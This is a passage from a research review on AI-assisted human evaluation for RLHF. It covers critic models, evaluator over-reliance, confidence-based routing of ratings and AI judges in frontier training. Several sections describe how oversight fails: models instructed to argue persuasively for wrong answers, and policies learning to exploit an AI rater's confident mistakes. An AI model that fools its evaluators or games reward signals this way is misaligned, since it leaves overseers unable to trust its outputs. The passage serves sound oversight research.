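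*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI proof checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions still held. People could recognize the errors here once a critic had pointed them out. But authors and experts are better able than most people to check a criticism of a proof, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the errors they would have found in the same time without the critic.

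None of these trials counted how many known errors people found with and without a critic. The best controlled measurements of this are still from 2022 and 2024, and they used critics far weaker than today's.

### From better judgments to a better policy

Even a large gain in error detection matters for training only if it leads to a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed it would but did not test this. In RLHF, a newly found flaw has an effect only if it changes which answer evaluators prefer. If a critic reveals one more minor flaw in each of two answers, the preference may stay the same.

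When critiques do change preferences, the effect on the policy can be very uneven. In the Python example from the first section, 60% of evaluators preferred the faulty answer B, and training raised the policy's rate of writing B from 20% to 65% with a KL penalty weight of 0.2 (1/β in that section's formula, with β = 5). If critiques reduced the preference for B to 52%, the policy would write B 27% of the time under the same penalty, so training would still make the bug more common. If they reduced it to 35%, the policy would write B only about 1% of the time. A critic that helps many evaluators but leaves the majority mistaken would slow the spread of the bug without reversing it.

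*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test by comparing reward models trained on human judgments made with different kinds of help. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of answer pairs. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, the qualities a good answer should have and how to judge it. For the third, they followed a full protocol that let them use search engines and ask language models for help, and required them to have code run before judging it. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves.

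| Help for annotators | Reward model's average benchmark score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Notes from a language model | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The researchers had earlier trained reward models on each of the three sets, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes' benefit is barely larger than that difference, while the full protocol's is clearly larger. In a related comparison, having language models select the training data without human involvement raised the score by only 0.1 points, so human judgment seems to have mattered too.

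The full protocol combined several kinds of help, so the experiment cannot separate the language models' contribution from that of searching the web or running code. The models also did not necessarily write critiques. The comparison covered only reward models, not policies trained with them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues cite research in which higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not reliably correspond to better results when those models were used to train a policy.

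Kenton and colleagues trained a policy with and without a critic. The policy trained with a critic reached slightly higher peak accuracy, but the evaluator was a model rather than a person. A direct test would collect human judgments of the same answers with and without critiques, train a policy on each set of judgments, and count the errors each policy makes.

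## When evaluators defer to a mistaken assistant

An assistant can raise an evaluator's average accuracy while making the evaluator worse at judging the answers the assistant gets wrong. In a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read GPT-3.5's explanations were more accurate overall than people with no help, but less accurate on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

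*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Jain and colleagues use a stricter test of over-reliance, which compares evaluators with and without an assistant:

over-reliance = accuracy without the assistant − accuracy with it, on items where the assistant is wrong

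On items where the assistant is right, the same comparison with the sign reversed measures how much the assistant helps. The share of those items that evaluators still get wrong is a simple measure of under-reliance.

Whether evaluators over-relied on an assistant can depend on the definition used. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. When the model was wrong, they adopted its wrong answer more often than not, which counts as over-reliance under the review's definition. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people without help, so many of them would probably have been wrong anyway.

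Researchers can also ask each person for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this reveals reliance only when the first answer and the advice differ. If they match, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

An average can hide over-reliance. Suppose evaluators judge 60 of 100 answers correctly without help, and an assistant judges 80 of the same 100 correctly.

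| | No assistant | Skeptical evaluators | Trusting evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments where the assistant is right (80 answers) | 48 | 64 | 76 |
| Correct judgments where the assistant is wrong (20 answers) | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| All correct judgments | 60 | 74 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | – | 10 points | 40 points |
| Under-reliance | – | 20% | 5% |

As evaluators become more trusting, their average accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, while over-reliance grows from 10 points to 40.

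*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern among people reviewing default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers using the AI caught most of its mistakes but followed some that unassisted reviewers had avoided. Its correct advice helped them more than these errors hurt them.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

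Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs, whatever their source.

Suppose an assistant approves `[[]] * n`, the faulty Python code from earlier sections. An evaluator who accepts the verdict without testing the code shows automation bias. An evaluator shows confirmation bias if they print the result, see the expected row of empty lists and become more confident, without trying the test that would expose the shared list. Confirmation bias can also lead to under-reliance, for example when an evaluator who already likes the code dismisses a correct critique of it. Giving evaluators more time to check should reduce automation bias, but it may strengthen a mistaken belief if they use the time to look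 for evidence that supports it.

Expertise only partly protects evaluators from an assistant's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

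### Questioning the model

Evaluators might avoid these biases by questioning the model or checking its claims elsewhere. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on questions that were hard for non-specialists.

In Study 1, each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave their own answer with a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to detect its mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and asking again. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

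Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. The average probability they gave to those answers rose from 53% to 81%. They also moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong, but only about half as far in log-odds as when it was right.

Before the conversation, half of the participants had also read two arguments by the model, one for each option. This made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants. Those who had read the arguments did better only on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs replication. The participants who had not read the arguments gave better-calibrated probabilities,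 probably because they trusted the model more and it was usually right.

In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, the participant still ended up with the right one. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that only 40 involved successful questioning, in which participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In 20 others, the model's replies supported the correct answer this time. Participants therefore caught the model's mistake through questioning in about a fifth of the 192 cases. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false claims were consistent.

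### Searching the web

In Study 2, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and people who did not were right 74% of the time. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and GPT-4 suggested checking whether the opening Lojban words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with the same words, so the check could not show which was better. But someone who found that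 GPT-4 had translated those words correctly might well trust the rest of its explanation more.

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

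Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study does not isolate it. On a difficult legal question, 20 minutes of searching might also mislead someone who had never seen the AI's answer. Ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and their average accuracy, 73%, was about the same as that of the 106 people who had seen them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether reading the answers first made good researchers less accurate.

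### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results than Study 1. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did better than either unaided people or the chatbot alone, and the researchers thought that questioning the chatbot had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a different pattern for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer.

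A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model's answers to the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and would guess the rest, for a score of about 48. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they score 30 + 49 = 79. If the model instead knows the same 30 answers and makes all its mistakes on the rest, it still scores 70, but so does the team. The team's advantage over the model comes entirely from knowledge the model lacks, so it shrinks as models learn more.

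The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the other test in Bowman's experiment, which involved reading long passages. Their reanalysis therefore explains at most part of the original result.

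### Assistants instructed to mislead

The models in those studies were meant to give the right answer, but other researchers have instructed assistants to argue for false ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a persuader tried to influence their answers. Compared with people working alone, they were more accurate when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for correct answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases, Claude was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

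Evaluators might learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students, who discussed five reasoning questions with a model told to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the last question, it always disagreed with the student's initial answer. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind on that question.

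| Last question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Model always right before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

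Students learned to discount the misleading model only when they saw the correct answers. When they didn't see them, it was about as persuasive as the helpful model (the gap in the last row could be chance). In the last two rows, the model always argued for a wrong answer against students who had been, on average, 95% sure of the right one. When it stated the wrong answer without arguing for it, far fewer students changed their minds (16–19% of those who never saw the correct answers).

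The students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued against them for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. They also knew much less about their subject than professional evaluators would, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute.

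Human evaluators usually get no feedback on their judgments, because developers who already knew the correct judgments would have little need for evaluators. Developers could still give some feedback by inserting errors into some answers and telling evaluators afterwards which errors they had missed. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this would help evaluators judge how far to trust an assistant, as long as the assistant made similar mistakes on inserted and real errors.

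Another possible safeguard is a second model that argues the other side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. One group questioned a single adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. This group's accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Another group read a debate between two copies of the model, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the nine-point difference in final accuracy is a fairer measure of the benefit than the group's 17-point gain. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than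 after hearing from a single adviser.

Deference looks especially bad when the assistant is right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare their methods with a model that gives its own best answer. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with a modern model's best answer.

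### Why deference does more harm in training

When an evaluator follows an assistant's bad advice during training, the evaluator's decision becomes a label that shapes many of the policy's later answers. In ordinary use, someone who follows bad advice makes one bad decision and may later discover the mistake.

Mistakes that evaluators make independently tend to differ and partly cancel out. When evaluators all use the same assistant, its mistakes push their labels in the same direction. Suppose 45% of unaided evaluators prefer the faulty Python function. With the settings used in earlier sections (β = 5 and a policy that starts by writing the faulty version 20% of the time), training would cut the rate at which the policy writes it to about 8%. If a mistaken assistant persuaded another 15 in every 100 evaluators, raising the preference to 60%, training would instead increase that rate to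 65%.

People do adopt an AI's labels in practice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labeled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. Models then scored much higher when tested against these labels than against labels from people working alone. Developers who use assisted labels to check an assistant may therefore overestimate its accuracy.

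A shared assistant can also make evaluators agree, which developers might take as a sign of reliable judgment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial with a paper that the ICLR conference had rejected. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people then rated it from a critique that ChatGPT had written without a score, and they could consult the paper if they wished. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

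Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings, but a trial with one paper and four raters cannot establish this. They also picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed, so any four new reviewers would probably have agreed more than the original ones. The raters were not copying a verdict, since the critique contained none, and ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when asked to rate it from the same critique. A proper test would have other people rate the same papers without the critique.

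Training can also make the assistant less accurate on the answers that evaluators see, because the policy may learn to write more answers that fool the assistant. In the example with 100 answers, suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while evaluators trust it as much as before. The skeptical evaluators' accuracy would fall from 74% to 65%, and the trusting evaluators' from 80% to 57.5%, which is below the 60% they would achieve without help.

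Deferring to the assistant is more dangerous if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer that builds its critic and its policy from the same model should therefore expect the critic to miss many of the policy's errors. Evaluators who take a lack of criticism as a sign of quality would approve answers containing those errors.

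### When deferring is reasonable

Deferring to an assistant that is usually right can be sensible. The participants in Study 1 would have done better by copying the model than they did by questioning it. Someone with no legal training has little reason to trust their own guess about contract law over a model that is right three times in four. Deferring means accepting the model's mistakes, but an evaluator who cannot tell which answers are mistaken would get more answers wrong by overriding it at random.

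*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a simple rule for such cases: when the AI disagrees, switch to its answer if your confidence in your own is below some threshold. Suppose a question has two options and the assistant is right 75% of the time. An evaluator is 60% sure of option A, but the assistant chooses B. If the evaluator's confidence is well calibrated and the two make mistakes independently, then

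P(B is right) = (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 67%

and the evaluator should switch. An evaluator who was 80% sure of A should not, because the probability of B would be only 43%. The threshold here is 75%, the assistant's own accuracy.

Evaluators may also defer when they would be more accurate than the assistant. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person who weighs the effort of solving a problem against the reward for a correct answer will accept an AI's answer if

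P(AI is right) > P(person is right) − cost of effort / value of being right

If an evaluator earns $10 for a correct judgment and would give up $1 to avoid the effort of judging, the evaluator gains by deferring to an assistant that is up to ten percentage points less accurate. This is bad for a developer who wants the more accurate judgment. The developer can make deferring less attractive by paying more for correct judgments or making them easier to reach, though paying for correctness requires some items with known answers.

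The argument for deference is strongest when the goal is a correct judgment on each item, someone has measured the assistant's accuracy on similar items, and the evaluator has no relevant knowledge that the assistant lacks. It weakens in training because the policy can learn to exploit the assistant's mistakes, so a measured accuracy of 75% may not last. An evaluator who always defers also adds nothing to the data, so the developer could train on the assistant's judgments directly, as in RLAIF, and save the cost of the evaluator.

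Evaluators can add information by overriding the assistant when they have specific evidence, such as a failing test. To check whether evaluators should still trust the assistant, a developer can have other people judge a sample of the policy's newest answers without the assistant, then investigate the cases where the two groups disagree.

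## Dividing evaluation between people and AI

A developer can decide in advance which judgments people make and which an AI makes, instead of leaving each evaluator to choose when to defer to an assistant. The aim is complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either would alone.

Complementarity requires some cases that people judge better than the AI, and a way to identify those cases beforehand. If a developer sends some items to people and keeps the AI's ratings for the rest, then

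gain over AI alone = share of items sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Suppose an AI judges 90% of answers correctly and people judge 80% correctly. If people are 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI on one particular tenth of the answers, sending them only that tenth raises overall accuracy to 92%. If nobody can tell which tenth it is, sending people a random tenth lowers overall accuracy to 89%.

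### When teams beat both people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

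Human-AI teams beat both people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's predictions, which was still below the AI. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

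The type of task also mattered. Working as a team hurt performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and helped when it was to create something (g = 0.19, though this could be chance). The usual judgment in RLHF, choosing the better of two answers, is a choice among fixed options. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

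Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers and used AI agents to find and read the studies. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Teams that divided the labour did better on both comparisons, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

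### Sending the AI's uncertain ratings to people

Jain and colleagues achieved complementarity on a task where the AI was better than people overall. The task was to decide whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers to users was accurate. Specially trained raters had supplied the correct labels for 1,918 such sentences.

The AI rater, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The AI's rating was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of outputs with that verdict. If 20 of 33 outputs had the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 0.61.

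The researchers used confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization. They kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used a majority vote of people recruited online. For example, if 21 of 33 outputs agreed, the confidence would be 0.64 and they would keep the AI's rating.

Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and their majority votes 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences at or below the threshold, the AI's accuracy was only 60.5%, while people's was 71.3%. The gain from routing was therefore

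280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 points

which raised the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, people saw web evidence that the AI had collected, and their majority votes on the same 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time. The same calculation gives a gain of about 3.5 points, and the researchers report a total of 91.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. Every threshold they plotted below 0.74 gave a higher total than the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing one particular value. Routing also reduced people's work, since they had to rate only 15% of the sentences.

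### What to show people on the hard cases

The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 uncertain sentences, so its help could easily have made people less accurate. To test this, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

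The table shows individual accuracy for five of the groups. The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
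| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI could find useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Without the AI's conclusion, people had to work out what the sources showed. People spent the longest on search results alone, but these did not help, so the AI's selection of relevant quotations seems to have mattered.

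People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. When the AI was more confident, and usually right, some of the other displays did better than quotations. So a display that looks best on a whole dataset may be a poor choice for the items routed to people.

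People still over-relied on verdicts when a warning said confidence was low, even if they saw no reasoning. The researchers' sample display labels a confidence of 65% "low", and confidence was at or below 62% for every sentence here. Wrong verdicts shown alone also lowered accuracy, but that drop could be chance. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

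The two opposed outputs did not measurably help or harm people. They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. People may have ignored the outputs.

The evidence for quotations is promising but modest. Quotations beat no help by six points (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine such comparisons in the experiment. They were significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of help.

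### When evaluators get better at the task

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of people, who had by then practised on this and similar tasks. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those with no help.

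Routing still raised the total, to 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations. The small difference between these totals casts doubt on how much of the earlier rise to 91.3% came from the quotations. The earlier experiment was open to anyone from the previous rounds, and its participants individually scored 75.1% on the uncertain sentences, barely more than practised people without help. Practice may therefore explain much of the improvement. A developer would need to keep testing whether its assistant still helps as evaluators gain experience.

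### Splitting the task itself

Routing gives each item to either a person or the AI. A developer can instead have both work on every item but do different parts of the job. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, used this approach to write detailed descriptions of short videos. Here the AI writes the draft and the person is the critic:

1. People label features that are easy to miss, such as camera angle and focus.
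2. A model drafts a description from the video and the labels.
3. A trained person writes a critique that explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model revises the description, and the person edits the critique until the result is accurate.

One draft described a diver with bent legs and his back to the camera. A person's critique explained that his legs stayed straight and that he flipped in mid-air to face the camera, and the model rewrote the description accordingly. The model could fix its mistakes without having to notice them itself, and the person did not have to write polished prose.

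Cen and colleagues report that 95% of descriptions needed only one round of critique and revision, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 1.4 rounds for descriptions of spatial layout. People using the workflow spent about 15 minutes per video, the same as crowdworkers who wrote descriptions from scratch, but their descriptions were 3.7 times as long (405 words compared with 110) and much more accurate. The crowdworkers had no training or detailed guidelines, so the workflow can't account for the whole difference. The 15 minutes also seem to exclude the initial labelling, which people did on a separate platform.

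The method depends on skilled critics. New annotators needed one and a half to three months of paid training, and only about 20 of more than 600 applicants went on to write critiques. To test whether the quality of the critiques mattered, the researchers damaged them in different ways and trained a model on each version. They then measured how often each model scored a corrected description above its draft. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

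| Critiques used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human, checked by a second person | 89.8% |
| Human, unchecked | 73.1% |
| Checked, with the suggested fixes removed | 67.2% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% |
| Checked, with a correction removed | 56.6% |
| Checked, with a false statement added | 47.1% |

People were much better critics than Gemini 2.5 Pro here, so they had a clear role. The benefit of a second reviewer also shows that even carefully selected people make mistakes that affect training.

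### Deciding before seeing the advice

In another arrangement, the evaluator judges an item alone, then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this can reduce over-reliance, because people have to think about the problem first. But it does not eliminate over-reliance. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the participants who questioned GPT-3.5 had also given their own answers first, and they still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

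The first judgment is useful even if the advice later changes it, because it gives the developer a label that the assistant has not influenced. But people have to judge every item before getting any help, so the method saves none of their time.

### Routing preference labels

Developers can also use routing to build the comparisons that train a reward model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, begin by having a language model label every pair of answers. They train a reward model on those labels and then calculate, for each pair,

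margin = score of the answer labelled better − score of the other answer

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, so the system keeps it. A strongly negative margin suggests the label is wrong, so the system reverses it automatically. People label the pairs between these extremes, starting near the strongly negative end. The researchers then train a new reward model on the corrected data and repeat the process.

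On two public datasets, this approach matched the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. The results were compared with the datasets' existing human labels, so the experiment could not show whether those labels were correct.

In the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human labels to decide where AI labels were most needed. They looked for human-labelled pairs that their reward model got wrong or had low confidence in, and retrieved similar pairs that nobody had checked. They retrieved eight new pairs for each one the model got wrong, four for one it got right with 60% confidence, and one for one it got right with 95% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. People's judgments could therefore influence many more labels than they had time to write, but mistakes in those judgments could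 spread in the same way.

### Confidence that predicts accuracy

Routing by confidence works only if low confidence marks the items an AI is likely to get wrong. Ideally, the confidence is calibrated, so that about 80% of ratings given with 80% confidence are right. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among repeated outputs, and found this measure fairly well calibrated.

Asking a model how confident it is can work much less well. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave GPT-5.6 descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict 100 rolls of each. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description revealed nothing about the weighting, and 15 when strong hints made its predictions almost exact. Sending people the items with the lowest stated confidence would have done no better than choosing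 items at random. The experiment used a single model and prompt design, so other questions might produce more sensible answers.

Uncertainty can also mean that people disagree. A model may predict that evaluators will split evenly between two answers because it has learned that opinion is divided, or because it lacks information about what they think. Another human label helps much more in the second case. Lail separated the two kinds of uncertainty using labels already collected for 3,113 pairs of sentences. For the same number of new labels, choosing items by the second kind removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

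A developer also has to set the threshold. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes how to do this with a separate set of human-labelled examples. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the AI's errors among the examples accepted at that threshold, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, if 100 accepted examples contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. The guarantee assumes new items resemble the labelled examples. During training, the policy's outputs keep changing, so the developer would need fresh examples.

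### When the AI is confidently wrong

People never see an item that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences above the threshold. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Sending people more sentences would not have solved this, because the AI was more accurate above the threshold than people were overall.

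Measuring confidence by repetition cannot reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time. If an AI rater approved `[[]] * n`, the faulty Python code from earlier sections, in all 50 outputs, its confidence would be 1 and no person would check the code. The margins in Xu and colleagues' method have the same weakness. If the language model consistently labels the faulty code as better, the reward model learns to score it higher and gives those labels large positive margins. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the labels that look safest, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch broad misunderstandings.

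For some kinds of material, an AI judge's confidence may be of little use in deciding which cases to send to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that sends uncertain cases from a cheap AI judge to a stronger one. Every language model tested was confident but performed close to chance when judging prose without a reference answer. A stronger AI judge is therefore not always a safe replacement for a person, and routing by confidence would send people few of the cases that need human review.

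A policy can learn to exploit the AI rater's confident mistakes during training, so a developer can also have people check a random sample of the confident ratings. In Jain and colleagues' data, a 5% sample would contain about 82 sentences and six of the AI's errors. With a sample that size, the developer would notice a large increase in confident mistakes but could easily mistake a small one for chance variation. The people checking would also miss some of the errors.

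## AI-assisted evaluation in the training of leading models

Companies that train the most capable models now use AI for much of the evaluation that people once did. The extent is only partly public, because the companies disclose very different amounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published plans, research and safety tests, but few details of how they reward their newest models. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek describe how they reward their models in technical reports. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a trillion-parameter Moonshot model, gives the fullest account. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer system in less detail.

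The table follows a training run from the first examples to the finished model.

| Stage | What AI does | Documented case | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing examples to imitate | Judges answers and discards poor ones | Kimi K2 | Judge some answers |
| Comparing answers | Writes critiques for the evaluator | OpenAI's 2024 plan for models like CriticGPT | Choose the better answer |
| Setting criteria | Helps draft lists of criteria | Research systems | Contribute expert knowledge |
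| Rewarding answers | Ranks or scores them | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 | Write some criteria and label some data |
| Testing the finished model | Tries to provoke harmful answers | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Run tests of their own |

### Filtering the examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers fine-tune a model on example answers. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier models wrote candidate answers, and either language models or people judged which to keep. Moonshot does not report what share each judged.

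Moonshot used AI for most of the work of producing examples of tool use, in which an agent operates software such as a calendar or a database. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. It paired each task with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the result. Language models played the users, and a simulator returned the tools' output. A model then judged each attempt against the rubric, and only successful attempts went into the training data.

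Here the judge's verdicts determine what the new model will imitate. If a simulated calendar accepts a meeting on 30 February and the rubric does not mention dates, the judge could pass the attempt. Moonshot acknowledges that simulations are imperfect. For programming tasks, it also ran real code and used the test results.

### Critiques for the people who compare answers

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to use models like CriticGPT to help collect human comparisons for RLHF. Evaluators would see the AI's critiques but still choose the better answer themselves. OpenAI warned that evaluators sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about flaws the model had hallucinated. It also expected some answers to be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate correctly.

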